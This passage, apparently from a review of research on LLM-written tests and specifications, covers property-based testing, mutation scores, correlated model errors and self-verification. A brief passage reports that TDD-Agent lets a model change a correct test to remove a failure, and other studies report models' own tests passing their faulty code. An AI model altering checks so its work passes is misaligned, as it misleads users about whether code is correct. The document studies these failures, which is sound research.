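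The experiment also tested the pass rate as a measure of confidence. The researchers ranked the drafts by the share of tests they passed, then calculated the proportion of accepted drafts that would be faulty at each possible cutoff. This proportion averaged 0.257 for tests written from the rules and 0.577 for tests written from the ticket without the instruction about invalid inputs. Because 30 of the 48 drafts were faulty, a perfect ranking would average about 0.26 and a random one about 0.63. The pass rate therefore ranked the drafts almost perfectly when the tests came from the rules, but little better than chance when they came from the ticket. This shows that the value of a pass rate depends heavily on the source of the expected results, although the tasks were easy and the comparison uses the weakest test writer.

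Rules can be incomplete or wrong, and the researchers tested both cases. When they removed the rules about invalid input, the tests caught only six of the 30 faulty drafts, though all the remaining expected results were right. When they added a wrong rule that matched the bug, 15 of 87 expected results were wrong, but the tests still caught every faulty draft because the correct rule was still on the list. If the wrong rule had replaced the correct one, the tests would probably have passed on the faulty code, as many did when a docstring described the buggy behaviour.

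### Requirements for whole applications

*Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to 25 complete applications, including imitations of Instagram, GitHub and Discord. Coding agents had built each one from a product requirements document, which describes what users should be able to do. The researchers' own agent, running on Claude Opus 5, read this document and wrote general rules before it opened the code. It then used the code to look for inputs that might break the rules, but it was not allowed to take expected results from the code. For comparison, the researchers adapted Maaz and colleagues' agent, which received only the code.

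The two agents found 169 distinct candidate bugs. The agent with the requirements found 126 and the agent with only the code found 113.

| Found by | Candidate bugs |
|---|---|
| The agent with the requirements only | 56 |
| The agent with only the code | 43 |
| Both | 70 |

In the imitation of Instagram, following a public account should take effect immediately. The agent that was given the requirements tested this for six possible histories between two users, and the test failed for one of them. If a user had asked to follow a private account that later became public, the request stayed pending, and so did every new request. An agent that reads only the code might easily mistake this for the intended behaviour.

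Both agents noticed that two parts of the Discord clone's code disagreed about whether a member could remove another member of equal rank. The requirements allow the removal, but the agent without the requirements suggested changing the part that permitted it to match the part that didn't.

Reading the code revealed different bugs. In one application, the sign-up form checked each username as typed, but the program then stored some names in a slightly different form, and those users could not log in. The requirements do not mention how to store special characters, so only a reader of the code was likely to think to test this. Of the 43 bugs that only the agent without the requirements found, 21 involved unusual or invalid input, compared with nine of the 56 that only the agent with the requirements found.

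These counts are somewhat uncertain because nobody had a list of the real bugs. Claude Opus 5 reviewed the failing tests and decided which ones exposed the same bug, without being told which agent had written them. Two of the researchers checked 25 of the candidates and accepted them all, although they doubted the practical importance of four. That result is reassuring, but it is compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%.

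The agents' prompts also differed in more than the source of the rules, so Shukla and colleagues ran a second comparison with closely matched prompts. One agent took its rules only from the requirements and the other only from the code. The requirements led to 78 candidate bugs and the code to 117, with 37 in common. Using the requirements therefore produced fewer candidates, but 41 of them were ones that the agent using the code had not found.

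Repeating the main experiment supports this reading. Over three runs each, the agent with the requirements averaged 123 candidates and the agent without them averaged 126. The six runs produced 270 distinct candidates, and each run found fewer than half of them. Some of the 99 bugs that only one agent found in the main comparison may therefore reflect ordinary variation between runs. The mix of bug types varied less. Input problems made up 26% to 27% of the candidates in each run with the requirements and 42% to 48% in each run without them. On PBT-Bench, where both agents had the same documentation, they found mostly the same bugs.

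### When nobody has written down the intent

Many functions have no requirements document or list of rules. A model can try to infer the intended behaviour from other evidence, such as the function's name, how other code uses it, or a pull request description.

In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 90 past bugs at Google. Before writing tests, the agent reconstructed the intended behaviour by writing down what each function requires of its inputs and what it guarantees, using the code, its comments and the places that call it. Over five runs, its tests caught 63.2% of the bugs, 9.8 percentage points more than those of an agent that skipped this step. The tests caught the bug in 54.9% of cases when the agent's notes covered the behaviour it violated, and in 19.4% when they didn't.

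However, the agent wrote its notes from the fixed code, and the researchers put the bug back only afterwards, so the notes could not have included the bug. The experiment shows that writing down the expected behaviour helps when the code is right, but not that a model can work out the intended behaviour from faulty code.

Haeri and Ghelichi had Claude Sonnet 4.6 fill the gaps itself by deriving the rules from the tickets. Tests based on its rules caught 47% of the faulty drafts and raised no false alarms, since the model mostly restated what the tickets contained. When they told it to concentrate on errors and extreme inputs, the tests caught every faulty draft but also rejected correct code in 33% of checks. The model could identify the right cases to test but not the correct results for them. For a function that reads Roman numerals, its rules treated lower-case letters as invalid, while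 the real rules allowed them.

Sometimes the code cannot show what result to expect. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want to keep one 2 or drop both, and a function or test for either result would fit the request. Lahiri concludes that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct.

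The TiCoder system makes that decision easier. A model writes several candidate programs, and the system looks for an input on which they disagree. It then shows the user a test and asks whether the expected result is right. In a small study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with this help, compared with 40% without it. They only had to answer questions about examples, not write a specification. The same approach could work for a doubtful comment. Someone who has never written down how `startsWithAny` should treat capital letters can still say whether "HELLO world!" should count as starting with "hell".

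## Whether the tests express the claim and could expose an error

All four views depend on how often a generated test is faithful to its claim and on how strong the tests are, meaning how often they would fail if the claim were false. Researchers can measure both. Running the tests on a second version of the code can filter out some unfaithful tests, and a better source of expected results can prevent others. But neither helps with a false statement that no test checks.

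### How tests depart from their claims

Some tests never produce a usable result. Vikram, Sunshine and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, print one that GPT-4 wrote for `timedelta`, Python's type for lengths of time. In shortened form:

```python
@given(days=st.integers(min_value=0))
def test_total_seconds(days):
    span = timedelta(days=days)   # crashes if days is too large
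```

The first line makes the Hypothesis library try many whole numbers from zero upwards. Python allows at most 999,999,999 days, so some runs crash before the test checks anything. In Java, a similar mistake, such as calling a method that doesn't exist, stops the test from compiling. Discarding these tests avoids false alarms but leaves the claims they were meant to check untested.

Other tests demand something the claim never said. NumPy's function `cumsum` returns running totals, so 1, 2, 3 becomes 1, 3, 6. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a test that amounts to this:

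```python
assert np.cumsum(a).shape == a.shape
```

According to the documentation, the output keeps the input's shape only if the caller names a direction to add along or the input is a simple list. For a table with rows and columns and no direction, `cumsum` correctly returns one long list, but the test fails because the model left out the documented condition. A model can also add a rule from its general knowledge. To test a function that looks for cycles in a network, GPT-4 checked that a network without cycles has fewer links than points. This rule holds for two-way links but not for one-way links, and it isn't in the documentation. The invented property in the study by Kang and colleagues, that calling a method has no effect, was the same type of mistake.

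A test can also be right but leave part of the claim unchecked. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, discuss a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A model wrote an assertion (a line that raises an error if a condition does not hold) with this structure:

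```python
if has_close_elements(numbers, threshold):
    assert some_pair_is_closer(numbers, threshold)
```

It checks the answer only when the function returns true. A function that always returned false would pass on every input.

The hardest mistake to notice is the silent correction of a false claim. For the old documentation of `startsWithAny`, a silently corrected test would be:

```java
assertFalse(startsWithAny("HELLO world!", "hell"));
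```

The test passes, although the documentation promised to ignore case.

Finally, a claim may be too vague to settle the expected result, and the test then picks one reading. If a list contains 2.0 twice, does it contain two numbers that are close together? The following test assumes that it doesn't:

```python
assert not has_close_elements([2.0, 2.0], 0.5)
```

The function counts the two entries as a close pair, so the test fails. The model's assertion about this function made the same assumption by comparing only numbers with different values. Naziri and colleagues count such a failure as a false alarm if the documentation leaves the behaviour open. Someone checking a comment may still want to know about it, since a reader could misunderstand the wording in the same way. Generating several sets of tests can help, because if two tests expect opposite results for the same input, the wording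 probably allows both.

### Tests written from documentation alone

Vikram and colleagues made an early attempt to measure both faithfulness and strength. Their paper first appeared in 2023, but the results here come from a later version that tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received the documentation of 40 functions from ten Python libraries and wrote property-based tests without seeing the code. The researchers ran each test on 1,000 random inputs and accepted it only if it never crashed or failed.

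GPT-4 did best when it first listed up to five properties and then wrote a test for each. Of its 733 tests, 400 never crashed, and 306 of those (42% of the total) also never failed. When it wrote a single test in one step, 25% were acceptable. Claude's share of acceptable tests rose from 7% to 31% with the two-step method. These results support Kang and colleagues' decision to have the model list properties first.

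Counting every failing test as wrong assumes that the documentation is true. To check the results, people read the documentation and judged 219 assertions from tests that had run without crashing. Of these, 173 (79%) followed from the documentation, and the rest required behavior that it did not support. Their verdicts on whole tests almost always matched the automatic ones. The 79% figure does not measure how often models silently correct a false claim, because when the documentation is true, a model that follows it writes the same test as a model that relies on its knowledge of the function.

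To measure how strong the tests were, the researchers had GPT-4 list five properties for each function and write up to five altered versions of the function to break each property. An altered version calls the real function and changes its result, for instance by reversing a list. A property counted as covered if a test passed on the real function but failed on at least one altered version. GPT-4's tests covered 41 of the 200 properties (20.5%), more than either of the other models' tests. But the acceptable tests from the same method detected 52% of the altered versions they ran on, so much of the shortfall probably came from tests that had already failed or crashed on the real function.

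The list of properties was not fully reliable either. One altered version of `cumsum` reverses the output to break a rule that GPT-4 had invented, that running totals never decrease. This rule is not in NumPy's documentation, and a running total decreases whenever the next number is negative.

Naziri and colleagues tried the same method with the much newer Claude Opus 5, on databases, compilers and other large programs. Only four of 30 sampled failures reflected real errors (13%, 95% confidence interval 5% to 30%), so even with a stronger model, a raw failure was not good evidence of an error. However, these programs are harder to test than single Python functions, and the method never runs its tests, so the model gets no results that could reveal a mistake.

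### Coverage and mutation scores

Developers rarely know which faults their code contains, so they often estimate the strength of tests indirectly. One measure is coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Statement coverage counts individual instructions, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. The core of `startsWithAny` looks roughly like this:

```java
for (CharSequence prefix : prefixes) {
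    if (startsWith(text, prefix)) return true;
}
return false;
```

Two tests can run every instruction and both outcomes of the `if`. One checks that "hello world" starts with "hell", and the other checks that it does not start with "xyz". Together they give 100% coverage of these lines, but neither could reveal an error in how the code handles upper and lower case.

Mutation testing comes closer to measuring strength. A tool makes many copies of the code, plants one small fault in each and runs the tests on every copy. The tests "kill" a faulty copy, called a mutant, if at least one of them fails on it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. If the fault changes `return true` to `return false`, the "hell" test fails and kills the mutant. If it replaces `startsWith` with a variant that ignores case, both tests still pass, which shows that they do not check case.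 (Most tools make simpler changes and would probably not try this one.)

A high mutation score can still mislead someone checking a comment. The silently corrected test would kill the mutant that ignores case, so it would raise the score while hiding the error in the documentation. Mutation testing starts with tests that pass on the original code, and the faithful test fails on that code, so it could not raise the score.

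In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) examined whether these two scores predict whether tests detect real bugs. They used the same 318 Java methods and 13 model configurations as in their docstring experiment, and collected about 101,000 tests. For each method, the models wrote one set of tests from the fixed code and another from the faulty code.

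| Comparison | Branch coverage and bug detection | Mutation score and bug detection |
|---|---|---|
| Between models, tests from fixed code | Strong (0.86) | Strong (0.86) |
| Within one model, tests from fixed code | Weak, usually below 0.2 | Weak |
| Tests from faulty code | Weak, both between and within models | Not applicable |

With fixed code, models whose tests reached more branches also tended to detect more bugs. The correlation comes from only 13 configurations, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.6 to 0.96. Among tests by the same model, higher coverage did little to predict which ones would detect bugs. With faulty code, coverage predicted bug detection poorly in every comparison. The researchers could not use mutation scores there because tests that expose a bug already fail before the code is mutated.

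Earlier studies of tests written mostly by people suggested that coverage and mutation scores looked useful mainly because larger sets of tests both score higher and detect more bugs. Zhao and colleagues found little sign of this in generated tests, where the number of tests was only weakly related to bug detection. Coverage may therefore help a team choose a model for writing regression tests, but it gives little reason to believe that a particular set of tests would expose a false comment.

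### Reaching a fault and recognising it

To expose a fault, a test needs an input on which the code behaves wrongly and an expected result that shows the behaviour is wrong. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. They call a fault triggered if the faulty program and a correct one give different results on a test's input, and detected if the test also rejects the faulty result.

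Five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 233,300 short Python programs, of which 73,785 were faulty. The researchers discarded every fault that at least a quarter of the available tests triggered, then kept the hardest remaining fault for each task and model, which left 6,066. They built sets of generated tests with high coverage or high mutation scores. With either measure, these sets triggered about a third of the faults on average but detected only 1% to 2%.

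The researchers took the inputs that triggered a fault and had a model write new expected results from the task description, without seeing the program. For the tests chosen by mutation score, average detection rose from 1.8% to 8.5%. The highest detection rate was 29%, for GPT-5 mini's faulty programs on one benchmark, where the original tests had triggered 77% of the faults. So more than half of those triggered faults went undetected, even though the model had a suitable input and a description of the right behaviour.

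The results for tests chosen by coverage look wrong. Detection did not change at all for any model or benchmark. Hamidi and colleagues say this is because they changed only the expected results, not the inputs. But detection depends on the expected results, so changing them should have made some difference. The average of 8.5% may therefore not be reliable either.

In *VIBEPASS*, Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They showed each model a programming problem and a faulty solution, told it the solution had a bug, and asked for one test to expose the bug. The table compares the averages.

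| Experiment | Faults triggered | Faults detected | Detected share of triggered faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamidi and colleagues, original tests | 32% | 1.8% | 6% |
| Hamidi and colleagues, expected results from the description | 32% | 8.5% | 26% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 64% | 61% | 96% |

(The figures for Hamidi and colleagues are averages over their models and benchmarks for tests chosen by mutation score.)

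In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the models had the most trouble finding a suitable input. About 86% of their inputs followed the rules of the problem, but only 64% triggered the bug. When an input did trigger it, the model nearly always gave the right answer for that input. The task was made easier, though, because the models were told there was a bug, competition problems define the right answer exactly, and the researchers had not kept only the hardest faults. When the models first had to decide whether the solution was faulty, only 50% of attempts produced a test that exposed the bug. A model that writes tests from a false comment gets no warning that the comment is false, so the results with advance warning probably overstate how well it would do.

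*PBT-Bench* shows that the type of test affects which difficulty dominates. Its designers planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and gave agents the faulty libraries and documentation of their correct behaviour. Most of the bugs appear only on unusual inputs, and the libraries' own tests caught none of them. The designers ran the agents with two prompts and examined samples of failed attempts from each.

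When given an open-ended request for a failing test, the agents wrote ordinary tests with hand-picked inputs. In 59% of the sampled failures the expected result was wrong, and in 32% the inputs missed the bug. The second prompt was a request for property-based tests of the documented behaviour. A general rule such as "decoding an encoded text returns the original" applies to every input, so the agent doesn't have to work out each result. Most of the sampled failures then came from the choice of inputs. In 31% the agent had made the test discard the inputs that would trigger the bug, and in another 31% the range of inputs was too narrow. The PostgreSQL test in the study by Naziri and colleagues also discards every query that the database rejects, so it could not detect valid queries being wrongly rejected.

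The prompt also affected how many bugs the models found. Claude Opus 4.8 found 39% of the bugs with the open-ended prompt, because it usually stopped after exposing one. With the prompt for property-based tests, it found 81%, close to the best model's 83%, while the weakest model found 42%. A simpler prompt, which only told it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation, worked as well for Opus 4.8. Someone checking a comment should therefore ask for tests of every statement, since a model told to find a mistake may stop at the first one. Claude Opus 5 has since reached 88% with Shukla and colleagues' agent that starts from the specification, and 85% with the agent that starts from the code.

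The 83% is much higher than the 20.5% that Vikram and colleagues measured, but the two studies used different scoring rules. Vikram and colleagues gave no credit to tests that failed on the real function. *PBT-Bench* doesn't penalize an agent for additional tests that raise false alarms, as long as another test finds the bug.

### Planting a false statement in the claim

Both *PBT-Bench* and Vikram and colleagues changed the code and left the documentation alone, which made true documentation false. A model that remembers a public library remembers the correct version. When the code has a planted bug, that memory supports the documentation and helps the model write a test that fails. When the code is correct and a comment about it is false, the same memory can lead the model to correct the comment silently. Tests that do well on planted bugs may therefore do worse on false comments.

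A direct measurement would change the claim and leave the code alone:

1. Choose comments that people have checked and found accurate.
2. Change one statement in each, for example from "case sensitive" to "case insensitive", and find an input on which the two versions require different results. For `startsWithAny`, "HELLO world!" with the prefix "hell" would do.
3. Have a model write the same number of tests from the original and the altered comment, without showing it the method's body and without revising tests that fail.
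4. Run all the tests on the unchanged code and compare how often they fail.

Suppose that at least one test fails for 15 of 100 original comments and for 55 of 100 altered ones. A failure would then be about 3.7 times (55/15) as likely when the comment is false. If one comment in ten is false, a failure raises the probability that a comment is false from 10% to about 29%, and if no test fails, the probability drops to about 6%.

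In document testing, longer comments have more chances to fail a test. Comparing two versions of the same comment also avoids this problem, because both versions have nearly the same length and describe the same code.

Altered comments that pass every test would also be informative. If no test used an input on which the original and altered comments imply different results, the tests did not check the false statement. If a test did use such an input and still passed, its expected result came from the original behaviour, which suggests that the model silently corrected the comment. Failures need a similar check, since they may come from a mistaken test of an unrelated statement.

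The result would depend on the planted errors. An error that blatantly contradicts the method's name might be easier to test than a natural mistake, or the model might be more likely to correct it. Private or newly written code would reduce the influence of memory. Realistic errors could come from developers' corrections, such as the 71 that Kiecker and colleagues collected.

Several experiments already contain parts of this design. Bae and colleagues had a model put errors into descriptions of code, but they used the descriptions to compare scoring methods. When Haeri and Ghelichi added a false rule to otherwise correct lists, some of the expected results were wrong. A planted false statement can therefore reach the tests without the model correcting it, at least for simple functions with precise rules. In the docstring experiment, tests exposed some of the conflicts between faulty code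 and correct docstrings. But there the error was in the code, so a model's memory of the correct code would have helped it.

### Whether reviewers notice a wrong test

A person could read each test before running it and reject those that do not match the claim. Kaufman and colleagues tested how well programmers do this. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions with their documentation and an assertion about the result, and asked whether the assertion was correct. The participants could assume that the function worked. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the assertions, and half were wrong.

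The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about the same in both cases, roughly four on a scale from zero to five. More experienced programmers did no better.

These rates suggest that review removes only some of the wrong tests. Suppose 80 of 100 assertions are correct, which is close to the share Vikram and colleagues found. Reviewers would accept about 59 of the correct ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The share of wrong assertions would fall from 20% to about 15%, but reviewers would also reject about 21 correct assertions.

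The gap between participants' accuracy on correct and incorrect assertions was widest for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function returns a single 1, but one incorrect assertion kept the duplicate from the first list and so listed 1 twice. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

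Written explanations did not help overall. Participants who saw a comment that described the assertion but left out one of its conditions were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% without any comment. That difference could be due to chance, but these participants were significantly more confident. Document testing attaches a note to each test stating the property it checks, so an incomplete note may lead a reviewer to trust the test more without judging it any better.

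In a separate study, ten programmers explained their reasoning aloud. They often compared the assertion with the documentation phrase by phrase. This works well when a condition is missing but less well when the logic is subtly wrong. In 18 of the 29 cases where they decided that an assertion was wrong, they had worked through an input on which it would fail, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. In the main experiment, people who accepted a wrong assertion spent an average of 97 seconds on it, compared with 123 seconds for those who caught the mistake.

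The experiment measured whether people notice a wrong assertion, so it does not show how well they would repair one. Newer models may also make different mistakes. But the results suggest showing reviewers concrete inputs and outputs as well as a test's code. A computer could run the assertion about common elements on many small lists and show the reviewer the case with the duplicate 1. Deciding whether the answer should contain 1 once or twice is much easier than finding that case by reading, and TiCoder's users did well with questions like this.

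## Whether claims and tests from the same model share errors

A model that misunderstands a task when it writes a claim may misunderstand it the same way when it writes the tests. Whether the mistake stays hidden depends mainly on who wrote the code.

### When a shared mistake stays hidden

Suppose a company asks for a function that counts how many days of leave an employee takes. Someone who is away from Monday 2 March to Wednesday 4 March takes three days. A model overlooks that the last day counts and writes this function, comment and test:

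```python
def leave_days(start, end):
    """Count the days of leave from start up to, but not including, end."""
    return (end - start).days

assert leave_days(date(2026, 3, 2), date(2026, 3, 4)) == 2
```

The function returns 2 and the test expects 2, so the test passes. The comment also describes the code accurately. But the company will record one day too few for every absence, and no test based on the same misunderstanding will reveal the error.

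The outcome can be different if only two of the three parts contain the mistake:

| Parts that leave out the last day | Code returns | Test expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment and test | 3 | 2 | The test fails and exposes the comment |
| Code and comment | 2 | 3 | The test fails and exposes the code |
| Code and test | 2 | 2 | The test passes, although the comment contradicts the code |
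| All three | 2 | 2 | The test passes |

The first row matches the main experiment of Kang and colleagues, where developers had written the code. A misunderstanding shared by the comment and the test is useful there, because the test then checks what the false comment claims. The last row shows the risk when a coding assistant writes all three parts, or when a docstring written from faulty code describes the bug as intended behavior. In CASCADE, a misreading shared by the test and the rewritten code causes a false alarm instead.

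### How shared mistakes weaken the evidence

If the question is whether a comment matches what the company wanted, shared mistakes make a passing test less informative. With pass rates of 80% for accurate comments and 60% for inaccurate ones, eight passes and two failures raise the probability that a comment is accurate from 0.80 to 0.91. Suppose shared mistakes raise the second rate to 78%. The same results then give

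```
4 × (0.80/0.78)^8 × (0.20/0.22)^2 ≈ 4.05,   a probability of 4.05/5.05 ≈ 0.80
```

so the ten tests have changed almost nothing.

If the code and the tests repeated the mistake for nine in ten inaccurate comments, the pass rate for inaccurate comments would rise from 60% to 78% (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60%). More tests would then hardly help, because tests that repeat a mistake in the code pass as often as tests of an accurate comment. Passing tests could rule out only the remaining tenth of inaccurate comments. In general, if the code and tests repeat the mistake for a share s of inaccurate comments, no number of passing tests can raise the odds that a comment is accurate above the prior odds divided by s. Here the prior odds are 4 to 1, so the limit is 4/0.9, or about 4.4 to 1, a probability of 0.82. If the code and tests repeated only half of the mistakes, the limit would be 8 to 1, or 0.89.

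Tests can also share mistakes with one another. If the results of any two tests have a correlation of r, then n tests carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

```
effective number of tests = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)
```

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, but correlated results share some of their error, and averaging does not remove the shared part. If the correlation between tests, r, is 0.5, ten tests count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent tests. A hundred count as just under two, and the number cannot exceed 1/r.

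A user can roughly correct the odds formula by shrinking the evidence in the same proportion. Eight passes and two failures originally multiplied the odds by 2.5. If the ten tests count as only 1.8 tests, the factor falls to 2.5^0.18, or about 1.18, and the probability is 0.83 instead of 0.91.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models that acted as judges and labelled the same items. At that correlation, the nine count as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average.

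### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers have long debated whether people working independently make different mistakes, because some safety systems depend on their doing so. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and a computer takes the majority answer. This works best if the programs rarely fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran every program on a million random inputs, and 23 of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten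 times the roughly 126 expected if the failures were independent.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. Knight and Leveson blame a gap in the students' understanding of geometry, not the wording of the specification.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents from several companies. They obtained 48 working programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too large if the points form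 a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by agents from different companies. A model that makes this mistake in the code could easily make it again when it works out a test's expected result.

Taking the majority answer of three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But the worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs, because a vote corrects a failure only when just one of the three programs fails on that input.

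*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measures how much it helps to mix models. The researchers had 12 models solve 224 programming problems and calculated how much a majority vote would improve the results if the programs failed independently. Groups of three programs by one model achieved 27% of that improvement, and groups with at least two models achieved 44%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures were more strongly correlated on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed value, than on ordinary ones.

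*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from the same family miss a mistake together almost as often as a single model would miss it. The results of Nogueira and colleagues support a weaker version of this claim, since voting helped somewhat even when the same model wrote all the programs.

All three experiments compare the failures with a calculation that treats every input as equally difficult, so some of the excess failures may come from inputs that are hard for everyone. The cause matters little to someone who relies on a generated test if the code and the test are both wrong on the same input.

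Faulty code passes a test only if the code and the test have the same wrong answer, and programs that fail together may give different wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice questions instead of code. In one dataset of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

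After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more than two from different companies on the first collection, and seven points more on the second. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors. But Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed on more distinctive inputs, so it is unclear whether shared mistakes in code will become more or less common as models improve.

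### Choosing programs by agreement

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, turned agreement between code and tests into a way of choosing programs. Their method has one model write 100 programs and several hundred tests for the same problem. It runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group receives a score:

```
score = programs in the group × tests they pass
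```

The method then returns a program from the highest-scoring group. In one problem, a function had to check whether all the numbers in a list were below a limit. A group of 61 correct programs passed 218 tests, while a group of 30 programs that mishandled numbers equal to the limit passed 226. Counting only tests would have favoured the incorrect group, but the correct group scored higher, by 13,298 to 6,780.

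The method raised the share of HumanEval benchmark problems solved by OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 47.0% to 65.8%. Generated tests can therefore be useful even when the same model writes the code. But the method assumes that the model produces programs and tests independently and that wrong programs rarely agree with one another.

The second assumption failed on a sorting problem. The function had to sort a list upwards if the sum of its first and last values was odd, and downwards if it was even. Some programs added up all the values instead. For the list 2, 1, 3, a correct program gets 5 and sorts upwards, while a wrong one gets 6 and sorts downwards. The method chose a wrong program because four wrong programs passed 138 tests, for a score of 552 (4 × 138), while three correct ones passed 158, for a score of 474 (3 × 158).

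For 53 of 164 problems, a weaker model, code-cushman-001, wrote at least one correct program, but the method did not rank that program's group first. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute about 80% of these cases to the model's failure to understand the problem.

Later systems use agreement for more than choosing programs. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) describes a system that discards generated tests if they do not fit the agreement between programs and tests. Such a filter could throw away the correct tests in the sorting problem. *TDD-Agent* (2026) lets one model revise both its code and its tests after a failure, so the model can end the disagreement by changing a correct test.

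### Tests that a model writes for its own code

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares the results of a model's tests on its own faulty programs with their results on correct programs written by people. Four models wrote tests from a specification alone. The table shows how often a set of tests passed.

| Model | Correct human program | The same model's wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
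| Fable 5 | 56% | 87% |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 49% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 17% |

Fable 5's own wrong programs passed its tests far more often than correct human programs did. A likely reason is that the tests required details that the specification left open, and the model's programs had filled them in the same way. The figures in the right-hand column are uncertain, because each model wrote wrong programs for only 7 to 20 of the software projects. For Fable 5, the 95% confidence interval is 71% to 99%, still above its figure for human programs. For GPT-5.6, the difference could be due to chance.

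These figures do not show that a pass is evidence against a program, since Fable 5's correct programs might pass their tests just as often. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes that comparison. The researchers asked models to repair programs that behaved differently after an update to Python, Node.js or SQLite. The prompt contained one ordinary example with its correct result. Each model wrote a whole program and one to five tests, and the researchers judged the programs with separate checks that the models never saw.

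| | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3.6-35b | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, out of those that ran | 94 of 137 (69%) | 109 of 174 (63%) | 176 of 199 (88%) |
| Correct programs that passed the model's own tests | 33 of 94 (35%) | 56 of 109 (51%) | 153 of 176 (87%) |
| Wrong programs that passed those tests and the example | 9 of 43 (21%) | 10 of 65 (15%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Correct programs among all that passed both | 79% | 85% | 91% |

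GPT-5.6-luna, the strongest of the three models, wrote the fewest wrong programs, but most of those passed its own tests. Of all its programs, 88% were correct, compared with 91% of those that passed. A correct program was about 1.3 times as likely to pass as a wrong one.

The other two models' tests rejected more wrong programs, but they also rejected at least half of the correct ones, because the expected results were often wrong. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) likewise reports that expected results are harder for models to produce than inputs. In that study, one model's success rate fell from 30.2% to 25.3% when it revised its programs using detailed results from its own tests.

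### Proofs against a model's own specification

A mathematical proof can cover every input, whereas a test checks one at a time. In formal verification, an author writes a specification in logical notation, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies it. But even if the proof succeeds, the specification itself can be wrong, and a model may have written it too.

In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) had four models write both the specification and the code for 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. The verifier accepted about 71% of the programs, but only about 44% were both accepted and had a specification that covered everything in the original request. More than a third of the accepted programs were therefore checked against a specification that left out part of what the user had asked for.

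In one Python problem, a function had to return one value if a condition was true and another if it was false. Claude Sonnet 5's specification covered only the first case, so a function that returned the wrong value in the second case would still have satisfied it.

The number of successful proofs can completely hide such gaps in specifications. In Rust, Kimi K2.7 Code produced 91 verified programs out of 100 both with its own specifications and with human-written ones, but only 57 of the 91 programs verified against its own specifications had complete ones. For DeepSeek V3.2 in C, code repairs guided by the verifier's error messages raised the number of verified programs from 34 to 60, but the number that also had a complete specification rose only from 8 to 11.

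A program with an incomplete specification may still handle the omitted case correctly. The researchers' automatic comparison also gives no credit for conditions it cannot interpret, so 44% may be too low. The gap is mostly due to missing requirements, so these specifications resemble weak tests. A wrong requirement would be harder to notice, because the verifier would prove that the code meets it.

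### Different models, hidden code and human examples

One remedy is to have a different model write the tests. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried this with four weaker models, replacing their own tests with ones written by code-davinci-002. The share of HumanEval problems each model solved rose by 1.8 to 11.0 percentage points. However, code-davinci-002 was also the best test writer, so the gain may come from its ability rather than from its being a different model.

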